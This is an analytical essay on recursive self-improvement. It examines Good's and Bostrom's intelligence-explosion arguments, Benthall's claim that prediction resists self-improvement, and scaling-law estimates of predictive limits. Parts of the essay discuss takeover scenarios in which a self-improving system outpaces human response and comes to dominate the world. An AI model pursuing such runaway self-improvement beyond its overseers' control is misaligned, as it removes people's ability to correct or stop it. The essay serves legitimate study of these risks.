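# Recursive Self-Improvement and Predictive Power: How Fast an AI Could Improve Its Own Predictions, and What Limits It

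## What prediction and self-improvement mean here

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain makes an AI system better at finding the next one. Such a process might accelerate, and if it carried a system far beyond human ability in a short time, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Whether this could happen depends partly on what improves. Predictive power is much easier to measure than intelligence. A system has predictive power if it gives high probability to what then happens, whether the subject is tomorrow's weather or the next word of a document. Statisticians have exact scores for this ability and a theory of how evidence should change a forecast. These tools can be used to study how much better a system could become by rewriting itself, and what it would still need from outside.

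### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic case for an explosion in 1965. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat it as the starting point of the whole literature on self-improving machines. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
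2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and would design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute if such a machine exists, but the fourth does not follow from Good's definition alone. Suppose the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds twenty units. Now suppose instead that every redesign adds ten units, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. On paper, infinitely many redesigns then fit into two years. Good's premises are compatible with both cases. They also leave open whether design needs anything besides thought, such as a chip factory or experimental results.

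Only some kinds of self-improvement would feed such a process. Zhang and colleagues use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to distinguish them. The lowest level covers software that changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. The next covers programs that improve at a task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Only systems at the top level improve their own capacity to improve, which Good's fourth step requires. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level.

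### Why prediction, and what it leaves out

Prediction is a fair stand-in for intelligence because so many other abilities depend on it. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, proposes that becoming more intelligent in a domain partly means making better predictions there. In his view, even hacking and social manipulation partly depend on predicting computer networks and people.

A more formal reason comes from the theory of universal AI, which studies an ideal agent that no computer could run but that sets an upper bound for real ones. The theory measures intelligence by average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites recent results indicating that most of the demanding computation in this ideal agent could in principle move into its predictor.

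Besides predicting, an agent has to choose actions whose benefits come much later and decide when exploring is worthwhile. Even a perfect rain forecast does not settle whether to move a wedding indoors. A system whose forecasts had stopped improving could therefore still become more capable by planning better with them, so a limit on prediction is only indirectly a limit on intelligence. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also warns that a language model's average prediction error can be an imperfect proxy for how well it performs language tasks.

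### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and it rains. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which here is −ln 0.8, or 0.223. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so here it is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better on both measures. If it had stayed dry, the log loss would have been −ln 0.2, or 1.609, and the Brier score would have been 0.64.

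One day says very little about a forecaster, so take ten days that look alike in the morning, and let rain fall on eight of them. Here are the average scores of three forecasters who each repeat the same number every day:

| Daily forecast of rain | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.196 |

The 80 per cent forecaster scores best on both measures, as it should. The overconfident 99 per cent forecaster beats a constant 50 per cent forecast on the Brier score but does much worse on log loss, because its two misses each incur a loss of 4.6 nats. Log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

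Even the winner has a log loss of 0.5. If nothing measurable in the morning separates the eight wet days from the two dry ones, no forecaster can expect to achieve a lower loss on days like these.

### Changing a forecast when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a forecast should respond to data:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability a system gives to a hypothesis before it sees the data. P(data | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed data. P(hypothesis | data) is the posterior, the probability the system gives to the hypothesis after it sees the data. P(data) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

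For example, a forecaster might consider only two hypotheses, a wet spell, when it rains on 80 per cent of days, and a dry spell, when it rains on 30 per cent. Its prior is 0.2 for the wet spell and 0.8 for the dry one, so its first forecast of rain is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40 per cent. It then rains two days running. If the days are independent within a spell, the likelihood of two rainy days is 0.8², or 0.64, in a wet spell and 0.3², or 0.09, in a dry one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.128 and 0.072, which sum to 0.2. The posterior for the wet spell is therefore 0.128 / 0.2, or 0.64, and the forecast for the third day rises to 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.3, or 62 per cent.

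If the forecaster had started at even odds, the same two days would have brought its probability to about 74 per cent. The difference made by the starting odds would become negligible over a long run of weather, but a hypothesis with a prior of zero would stay at zero however many days the forecaster observed.

### Four sources of error

The same forecaster can show where prediction error comes from. Suppose that it rains on 90 per cent of days in the current spell, that the forecaster does not consider that rate, and that nothing measurable distinguishes one day from another.

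A forecaster who knew the true figure would average a log loss of 0.325. This is the irreducible error, which remains because the world leaves the outcome undetermined. The forecaster in the example can do no better than become certain of the wet spell and announce 80 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.362. The extra 0.037 comes from what its model cannot represent. After only two days of rain it announces 62 per cent, and its expected loss is 0.527, so having too little data adds another 0.165. If the forecast had to go out before the forecaster had worked through the second day's rain, it would announce 50 per cent based on the first day alone, for an expected loss of 0.693. The last 0.166 comes from what it did not compute in time.

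The sizes of the parts are specific to this example, and the boundaries between them are not entirely sharp. With even starting odds, the same two days would have reduced the expected loss to 0.407, removing most of the loss due to scarce data without any new data. But a different pair of starting odds could just as easily have increased the expected loss.

### The split in a language model

Language models offer real numbers for a split of this kind. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its average log loss over many tokens measures its predictive power on text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses they ended with:

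L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average log loss per token, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. The fit estimates the other five values, which are constants. A and a determine how much a model's limited size adds to the loss and how fast that amount shrinks as N grows. B and b do the same for limited data. E is the loss that would remain if N and D both grew without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues take E to correspond to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have about the next token.

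So E is the error that comes from outcomes being undetermined, and A/N^a is the error that comes from what the model cannot represent. B/D^b combines the error from information missing from the training text with the error from information that was in the text but was not learned, because training passes over the text once and stops after a finite number of steps. No term covers the computation a model does when it answers.

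The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. When they refitted the formula, they got noticeably different values. Rounding explained a good part of the gap. The original team had found b to be 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. A member of that team confirmed the other cause, a fitting program that had stopped too early.

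The table compares the unrounded constants with those from the refit. The last four rows show the results of applying each fit to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Fit of 2022 | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
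| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size term, A/N^a | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^b | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss if N grows without limit | 1.836 | 1.892 |

As N grows without limit and D stays fixed, A/N^a approaches zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^b. Under either fit, an infinitely large Chinchilla trained on the same text would have a loss only about 0.08 nats per token lower. The probability it typically gives to the correct token would rise by 8 or 9 per cent. Halving the data term, B/D^b, would take about eleven times as many tokens under the first fit and nearly seven times as many under the refit.

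The fits agree much less about how far Chinchilla stood from the floor. The gap between its total loss and E is 0.228 nats in one column and 0.157 in the other. A fitted E is a poor guide to the true limit on prediction. Nobody measures it directly; it is the loss that remains in the fitted curve when the other terms go to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the study's practical advice, about 20 training tokens per parameter, holds up under substantial perturbations. But adding a constant to the parameter counts, or subtracting one, moved E between 1.565 and 1.897. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, found a more extreme case, in which the estimated floor could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit, because a different data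 exponent made up the difference.

Later work has also found fault with the formula itself, which adds the size and data terms together and so assumes that neither affects the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that size and data do interact. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also suggests that they do. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E. This cut the error in predicting the largest models from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent on their own runs, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent on another team's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the older formula becomes less accurate as the gap in computing power widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it has to predict, which is a reason to doubt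 its limit as N goes to infinity. With the new exponent, that limit becomes E + (B/D^b)^k, so fixed data still leave a floor above E, though at a different value.

That floor depends on the training method as well as the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and made the models bigger. Under the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it had fitted the quirks of its training text. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.34, and retuning the models for averaging lowered it to 3.27, a total reduction of 0.16 nats with no new data. However, the limits are extrapolated from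 small models, and the better methods use far more computation. These figures also can't be compared with Chinchilla's, because the text and the way it was split into tokens were different.

Both sets of constants in the table describe 2022 models in their first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. The constants are useful here as a worked example, not as a forecast for current systems.

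### Who improves what, and how fast

Self-modification alone means a system changes its own code, weights or assumptions with no new data and no new hardware. The rain forecaster could speed up its arithmetic to include the second day's rain in its forecast on time, and it could add the missing hypothesis of a 90 per cent spell, but it could not observe a third day. Benthall's case against an explosion concerns this restricted situation, which he analyses through four factors: the accuracy of the calculation, its speed, the prior, and the data.

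The research loop is much larger. It consists of AI systems, people, computers and experiments that together produce better AI systems, which then join the work. Genewein and colleagues use this broader sense when they define recursive improvement as AI helping with its own research and development, and they include better chips and new data among its products. A proof that self-modification alone has a limit would therefore not show that the loop has one. Likewise, if a laboratory improves its models quickly with AI help while also buying more processors and collecting more data, its progress is no evidence of what a system could do using only what it already has.

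*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that a change is always an improvement according to some evaluator, such as a test suite or a human judge. Nearly all the work it covers improves systems against a fixed, external evaluator, with people still checking the results. Prediction has an unusually objective evaluator, because the predicted event either happens or does not. But new outcomes are new data, so a system restricted to self-modification can only score its revised version on old records, where a lucky fit and a real improvement may look the same.

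E + B/D^b gives a ceiling on predictive power for one training method and a fixed body of text, but it has no term for time, so it doesn't show how fast a system approaches that ceiling. Claims about an explosion are usually claims about rates. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, where the growth rate stays constant, from hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with the quantity itself and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. They expect practical obstacles to slow any such growth well before then. Log loss cannot improve without limit in any case, since on average it cannot fall below the irreducible error. A system that halves the remaining gap every month approaches the same loss as one that halves it every ten years.

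## The argument that prediction resists self-improvement

Benthall estimates how fast self-improvement would be using an equation from *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that his paper sets out to refute. He leaves the equation unchanged and argues that, for prediction, one of its terms is too large for a system to set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

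### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a team doubles its effort and the system improves no faster, recalcitrance has doubled. Bostrom gives no units for these two quantities or for the rate of improvement, and he calls the equation qualitative until someone supplies them. Until then, the equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides equal.

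How fast intelligence grows depends on how the two terms change as the system improves. Effort comes from the system, the project building it and the rest of the world. Early on, the system contributes very little. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than everyone else combined, so each further gain in its intelligence noticeably increases the total effort. If all the effort comes from the system and recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially.

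In Bostrom's other worked example, recalcitrance falls. Before the crossover, outsiders supply a constant effort c, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce this exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. Bostrom supposes that it continues to do so after the crossover, so that dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months, and capability in the equation becomes infinite at 18 months. The arithmetic is correct, but Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration. He adds that its assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

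Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance could be low around human level. A project could buy more computers and run more copies of the system. The system could quickly read what people have already written. If one missing insight had held the field back, the system might jump well past human level once somebody found it. He concludes that a takeoff lasting from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades, though he does not rule out the slow case.

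### Benthall's added premise

Benthall reconstructs the rest of Bostrom's case as a chain of propositions. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to raise its own intelligence. As its intelligence rises, so does its optimization power, and growth accelerates if recalcitrance is low enough. Recalcitrance is probably lower for machines than for people because of the physical properties of computers. A system whose intelligence grows exponentially will gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world, and its goals are unlikely to match human ones. Benthall provisionally accepts that exponential growth would give a system that advantage, but he disputes the assumption that recalcitrance is low.

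Nobody can measure the recalcitrance of intelligence in general, so Benthall proposes to examine particular tasks for which statistics and computer science have definite results, starting with prediction. He connects it to Bostrom's argument through the premise that improving in any domain, including that of improving one's own intelligence, partly means predicting better in it. He infers that if prediction is highly recalcitrant, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion.

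That inference holds only if every kind of improvement requires better prediction. "Partly" is too weak to establish this, since better planning with the same forecasts is also an improvement. Self-improvement is also an awkward domain for Benthall to include, because the predictions that matter there are about which changes to the system's code will work, and the system can check many of them by running altered copies of itself. It can test whether a change makes the code faster using only computing time, but it needs records of actual weather to test whether the change improves its weather forecasts.

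### Four ways to predict better

Benthall models the predictor as an agent that applies Bayes' rule. For each of his four factors, he gives the best possible performance and the recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) the agent would face.

| Factor | Bound on performance | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect Bayesian update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The limit of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
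| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the agent cannot alter it |
| Data | None | Unknown |

Many real systems only approximate Bayes' rule, so they can become more accurate by applying it more exactly, but this improvement stops once the calculation is exact. Once the rain forecaster has correctly calculated a 62 per cent chance of rain, more careful arithmetic cannot improve the forecast. Speed has a similar limit. A system can look for faster algorithms and confirm with proofs or benchmark tests that they are faster, but only until it reaches the maximum speed its processors allow.

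Benthall's argument about the prior depends on defining it as whatever bias the agent did not learn from data. If the agent revises its assumptions because of data, it is updating rather than changing its prior, and if it revises them without data, any improvement is luck. He therefore argues that, strictly speaking, an agent has no intelligent way to change its own prior.

Data have no such ceiling, but the agent has to interact with whatever it is predicting to collect them. How hard that is depends on the environment, and Benthall does not try to estimate it. He also points out that more data may not improve predictions, since even a perfect update on a biased sample can make them worse.

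From this Benthall concludes that the barriers to an explosion through algorithmic changes are "prohibitively high", and that a system trying to predict better would above all need faster hardware and better data. The table doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Accuracy and speed have infinite recalcitrance only at the limit, which leaves open how quickly they could improve before then. The recalcitrance of data is unknown, so it supports neither side. The prior is the only factor for which he claims improvement is impossible from the outset, so his conclusion depends heavily on a definition.

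### Recalcitrance that rises with intelligence

Before he turns to prediction, Benthall makes a more general point with algebra. Suppose that effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here b is the effort from outside, and a is the effort that each unit of the system's own intelligence adds. The recalcitrance at zero intelligence is d, and c is how much each further unit of intelligence adds to it. Benthall expects c to be positive because a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for the rest. As the system's intelligence, I, grows, b and d matter less, and the rate of improvement approaches a/c. In this model, growth therefore becomes linear instead of exponential.

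The result is right, but Benthall is wrong that the rate approaches a/c from below whenever all four constants are positive. This happens only if ad is greater than bc, because the slope of the rate with respect to I is (ad − bc) / (cI + d)². If a, c and d are all 1, then as I goes from 0 to 10, the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.95 when b is 0.5 and falls from 5 to 1.36 when b is 5. Both rates approach 1 as I grows. The second case describes a system that a large team improves quickly at first and then more slowly as the work gets harder, and it suits Benthall's argument at least as well as the first.

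He is also wrong to say that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance *increasing* in intelligence". Bostrom mentions it several times in Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, where he writes that the easiest improvements often come first and that recalcitrance increases as they run out. For software copies of human brains, he expects recalcitrance to plummet once the first copy works and possibly rise again later. He compares the general problem to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. He also argues that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance increased moderately, provided that effort grew quickly enough.

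The chapter has two models, one in which recalcitrance stays constant and one in which it falls. Benthall's algebra provides a worked example in which it rises.

### How much depends on the exponent

Whether "moderately increasing" recalcitrance permits an explosion depends on how fast recalcitrance grows relative to effort. Suppose effort grows as I^m and recalcitrance as I^q, where I is intelligence. Then dI/dt = I^p, with p = m − q. The table below shows a system growing from I = 1 to I = 1,000 for four values of p. In each case, intelligence initially grows at one unit per unit of time. The second column assumes that effort is proportional to intelligence (m = 1).

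| p | Recalcitrance as I grows | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 500 to 1,000 | Time from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises in proportion to I | 1 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.5 | Rises as the square root of I | 0.83 | 18.5 | 61.2 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | Falls as 1 over the square root of I | 0.59 | 0.03 | 1.9 |

The first doubling takes a similar time in every row, so the four systems would be hard to tell apart from their early growth alone. The final doubling takes nearly 20,000 times as long in the first row as in the last row. If the unit of time is a year, the thousandfold increase takes about 1,000 years in the first row and less than two years in the last, where the solution reaches infinity after exactly two years.

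With a square-root increase in recalcitrance, reaching the same level takes about nine times as long as it would with constant recalcitrance. Growth still accelerates in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Effort might also grow faster than intelligence, because a project with a promising system can attract more money and run more copies. If m = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the exponent p is back at 1. This is Bostrom's point about effort outpacing recalcitrance. Finding p would require measuring both effort and recalcitrance in real research, and neither Bostrom's chapter nor Benthall's paper does this.

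The starting speed also matters. With p = 0.5 and a time unit of one day, the thousandfold increase takes two months. So even when p is below 1 and growth is not explosive in the mathematical sense, the AI could still improve faster than people can respond.

### Where the limits lie

When Benthall posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, the first objection was that he had confused the claim that recursive self-improvement must stop somewhere, which nearly everyone accepts, with the disputed claim that it will not happen at all. According to the objection, an upper bound far above human ability has no bearing on what happens near human ability, the range that matters for Bostrom's argument.

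The objection applies even inside Benthall's own model. Suppose a and d are 1, and b is 0, which means the system does all the work itself. If c is 1, raising intelligence, I, from 1 to 1,000 takes about 1,006 units of time. If c is 0.001, it takes 7.9 units, barely longer than the 6.9 it would take if recalcitrance never rose. Recalcitrance is a linear function of intelligence in both cases, and growth eventually becomes linear in both, but in the second case this happens only after the system has become hundreds of times more intelligent.

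A similar calculation applies to the infinite values in the table of four factors. Suppose a system's error exceeds the lowest achievable error, and constant effort reduces this excess at a rate equal to its current size per unit of time. Recalcitrance, measured as effort divided by the rate of improvement, then goes to infinity as the excess approaches zero, as Benthall requires. But half of the excess is gone after 0.69 units of time, and 99.9 per cent of it after 6.9. A system can therefore approach the limit quickly even though its recalcitrance goes to infinity there.

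Another LessWrong commenter thought Benthall had overreached but was right that nobody should treat recalcitrance as a constant. The commenter observed that real exponential growth always levels off, whether in a nuclear explosion or in mould in a refrigerator, though the two differ in scale. A third commenter argued that many modest limits could still permit a huge total gain, since fivefold improvements at around 30 places in a system would multiply to about 10^21. Multiplying is reasonable for independent gains in computing speed, but not for reductions in prediction error, because all the improvements together can remove only the reducible part of the error.

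### Approximations, assumptions and a stock of data

Another commenter on the forum challenged Benthall's account of what an intelligent predictor does, arguing that if reasoning were only the repeated application of Bayes' rule, people would differ in intelligence only because of their processing speed and available data. In the commenter's view, much of the skill lies in finding good approximations to P(data | hypothesis) when memory and data are scarce.

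The rain example leaves out this difficulty because it supplies the likelihoods for both hypotheses. In practice, someone has to work out how likely rain is tomorrow if a storm is approaching, usually with a simplified model of the atmosphere. There can also be too many hypotheses to check. A question that depends on 60 yes-or-no factors has 2^60 possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years. On many real problems, a system therefore falls far short of Benthall's perfect update and could improve its predictions by finding better shortcuts.

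The same commenter rejected the claim that good priors can only be an accident, arguing that systems learn useful assumptions from experience, or through optimization "in a box", and that learning them is a large part of becoming capable. Benthall could answer that assumptions learned from experience are not priors in his sense. But that would weaken his argument, because the assumptions that matter in practice would then fall outside the one factor he calls unalterable. They would belong under accuracy or data, where he has shown only a distant limit or nothing definite.

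The commenter accepted that recalcitrance eventually goes to infinity if no new data arrive, but argued that ruling out an explosion requires it to rise at least linearly with intelligence throughout the range of interest, and that Benthall's paper gives little support for this. The table of exponents suggests that this requirement is slightly too strict. If effort is proportional to intelligence, any power-law rise in recalcitrance prevents exponential growth, and a linear rise removes the acceleration altogether.

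The commenter partly agreed with Benthall about data, writing that strictly limiting a system's access to it would probably slow an explosion. But a system with internet access, the commenter added, would have more data than it could process in any reasonable time. Bostrom had called this a content overhang, meaning a stock of ready-made knowledge that becomes usable all at once. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

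In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the overhangs in hardware and content are one-off and have probably been used up already. The reader concluded that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on an enormous increase in optimization power. The history of language models supports the point about content. Bostrom's imagined system reads the library of human writing only after reaching human level, whereas developers train language models on huge collections of text from the beginning. How much of the content overhang remains also depends on how much a model fails to learn from text it has already seen.

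### Sotala's case for headroom

Kaj Sotala makes the most developed opposing case in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). Sotala cites Benthall only in passing, but the two start from nearly the same premise. Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but argues that people need not be close to them and that an AI need not take long to move from below human level to above it.

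Sotala's main reason comes from biology. The size of the birth canal limits the brain's volume, and the brain's energy needs limit its number of cells. Neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly at the level these constraints allow. He also considers the possibility that returns were diminishing all along but were still large enough for natural selection to favor more intelligence.

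Sotala supports the case with two bodies of evidence about people. The first comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that competed in a forecasting contest. Its best participants became known as superforecasters. In the first year their Brier score was 0.25, against 0.37 for the project's other forecasters, on a scale from 0 to 2 (about 0.13 and 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1). They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else, and takes this as a sign that modest improvements in reasoning can greatly extend the range of prediction.

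The other evidence is a study of over 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Within the top 1 per cent of ability, 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter. Among people at the level of 1 in 10,000, 19 per cent did. This suggests that greater ability still helps at the top of the human range, but patents are a poor measure of predictive power. A patent goes to the first applicant, so a slight lead over rivals can be enough to win one.

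Sotala expects AI systems to gain partly from running larger simulations. People's mental simulations tend to include about three causal factors, while computer models can include thousands. In one of his examples, an economist used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts named only two of these and produced no simulation. Sotala concludes that a small addition can make a large difference. But if three well-chosen variables provide most of the accuracy, as this example could suggest, the ability to include thousands more may add little.

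Sotala's discussion of data is the part most relevant to Benthall's argument. Learning requires feedback, but a learner can get it from records. Chess players study published games by guessing the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and they spend more time on this than on playing opponents. An AI system could likewise test its predictions of human behaviour against the enormous amount of social interaction stored online. Sotala thinks an AI could also learn software security and mathematics with little contact with the outside world, but would probably need new experiments to learn physics.

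By Benthall's standard, downloading those records would still count as acquiring data from outside. Sotala's argument is therefore consistent with the claim that a predictor needs data, but it makes that claim much less reassuring, because in many domains people have already collected the data and a system could download them quickly.

Sotala became more cautious as the paper developed. In the abstract of the first draft, circulated under the same title, Sotala (2016) called it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within "mere days or weeks" and wrote that the limits of prediction hardly seem to set a meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities. The abstract of the revised manuscript omits both statements and concludes only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. In the text of the revision, Sotala adds that rapid development "cannot be ruled out" and that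 its speed would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware became available.

### What survives

Benthall writes in his abstract that the paper "considers and rejects" the possibility of a system improving itself into a superintelligence that destroys humanity. He claims less in the body of the paper, where he twice describes his reasoning as not decisive against an intelligence explosion and admits that statisticians could dispute his Bayesian formulation of prediction. He also allows that a system able to improve its own hardware could become faster. His advice is hard to reconcile with the abstract too. He argues that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms. One LessWrong commenter took this advice as a sign that Benthall knew he had not refuted Bostrom.

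His claim about self-modification alone does hold at the limit. A system with fixed data and processors has a best possible performance that it cannot exceed by rewriting itself. But the paper doesn't estimate how far any system is below that limit, so it cannot rule out a large and rapid improvement before the limit is reached.

The part about outside resources is stronger. Past a certain point, better prediction requires new observations or more computing power, and neither depends only on the system's intelligence. If each addition is harder to get than the last, recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and a steep enough rise would prevent an explosion. Benthall states this as a conditional. To make it a forecast, he would need to know how hard it is for a system to get data and hardware at each level of ability, and how much more effort a better system could put into getting them.

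## Computing the same predictions faster and more accurately

How much a system can gain by rewriting its code, without new data or processors, depends on how far its accuracy and speed start below Benthall's limits.

### Why exact updating is out of reach

The rain forecaster had two hypotheses, so it could calculate P(data) by adding two products. With n yes-or-no factors, it would have to add 2^n products. A computer 1,000 times faster could therefore handle only about ten more factors in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

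Some problems have a structure that removes most of this work. If 60 yes-or-no factors are independent and each affects the data separately, the sum over all 2^60 combinations splits into a product of 60 short sums. The system then adds 120 terms instead of more than 10^18 and gets the same answer. But when the factors interact, no known shortcut works in every case. Exact inference in a network of linked yes-or-no variables is NP-hard, which means a fast method for all such networks would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody has found a way to solve quickly.

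Real systems therefore approximate, often by simulation. Suppose a forecaster's model implies a 62 per cent chance of rain, but the forecaster has to estimate this figure by simulating tomorrow 100 times and counting the rainy runs. The estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which adds about 0.005 nats to the average log loss. Code that runs 52 times as many simulations in the same time reduces the added loss to about 0.0001 nats. Although the calculation is much more accurate, the forecast barely improves because it was already almost as good as the model and data allowed.

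Simulation works much less well when the important hypotheses are rare. If only one combination in a billion fits the data, a hundred random tries will almost certainly miss it, and a better search method could greatly change the forecast.

### Searching for the fastest program

The mathematician Leonid Levin devised an early method for a machine to find programs by itself. It works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs every possible program in parallel, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, and checks each output until one is right. If a program of l bits solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). That factor is about a million for a 20-bit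 program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, which is only about as long as 12 characters of text.

Hutter devised a method that replaces this multiplier with a factor of 5. It starts from any correct program for a well-defined problem, however slow, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The first uses 10 per cent of the computing time to go through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit, it adds that program to a list.
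2. The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate those time limits for the current input and find the lowest.
3. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run the program with the lowest limit so far. It runs it for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches when a faster program turns up.

The main idea, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), is to search the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. The total running time for an input x is then at most

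5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any program for which such a proof exists, and c and d are constants that depend on that program but not on x. The program may be one that nobody has discovered. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers), which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. If there is a provably correct method that needs only about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm comes within a factor of five of that time for large enough n.

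However, "large enough" is far beyond any practical size. The constant c doubles with every extra bit in the proof. By Hutter's formula, a proof 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, makes c greater than 10^302 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. Hutter himself calls his bounds "tremendous". His theorem shows that a machine could come close to the best provable speed without outside help, but it gives no reason to expect this within the lifetime of the universe.

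The theorem also needs a formal specification. "Apply Bayes' rule to this model and these records" could be one, but "predict the weather well" could not.

### Proof before every change

Hutter's search procedure never changes itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher tries candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof. The machine makes a rewrite only if the proof shows that switching now has higher expected value than keeping the current code.

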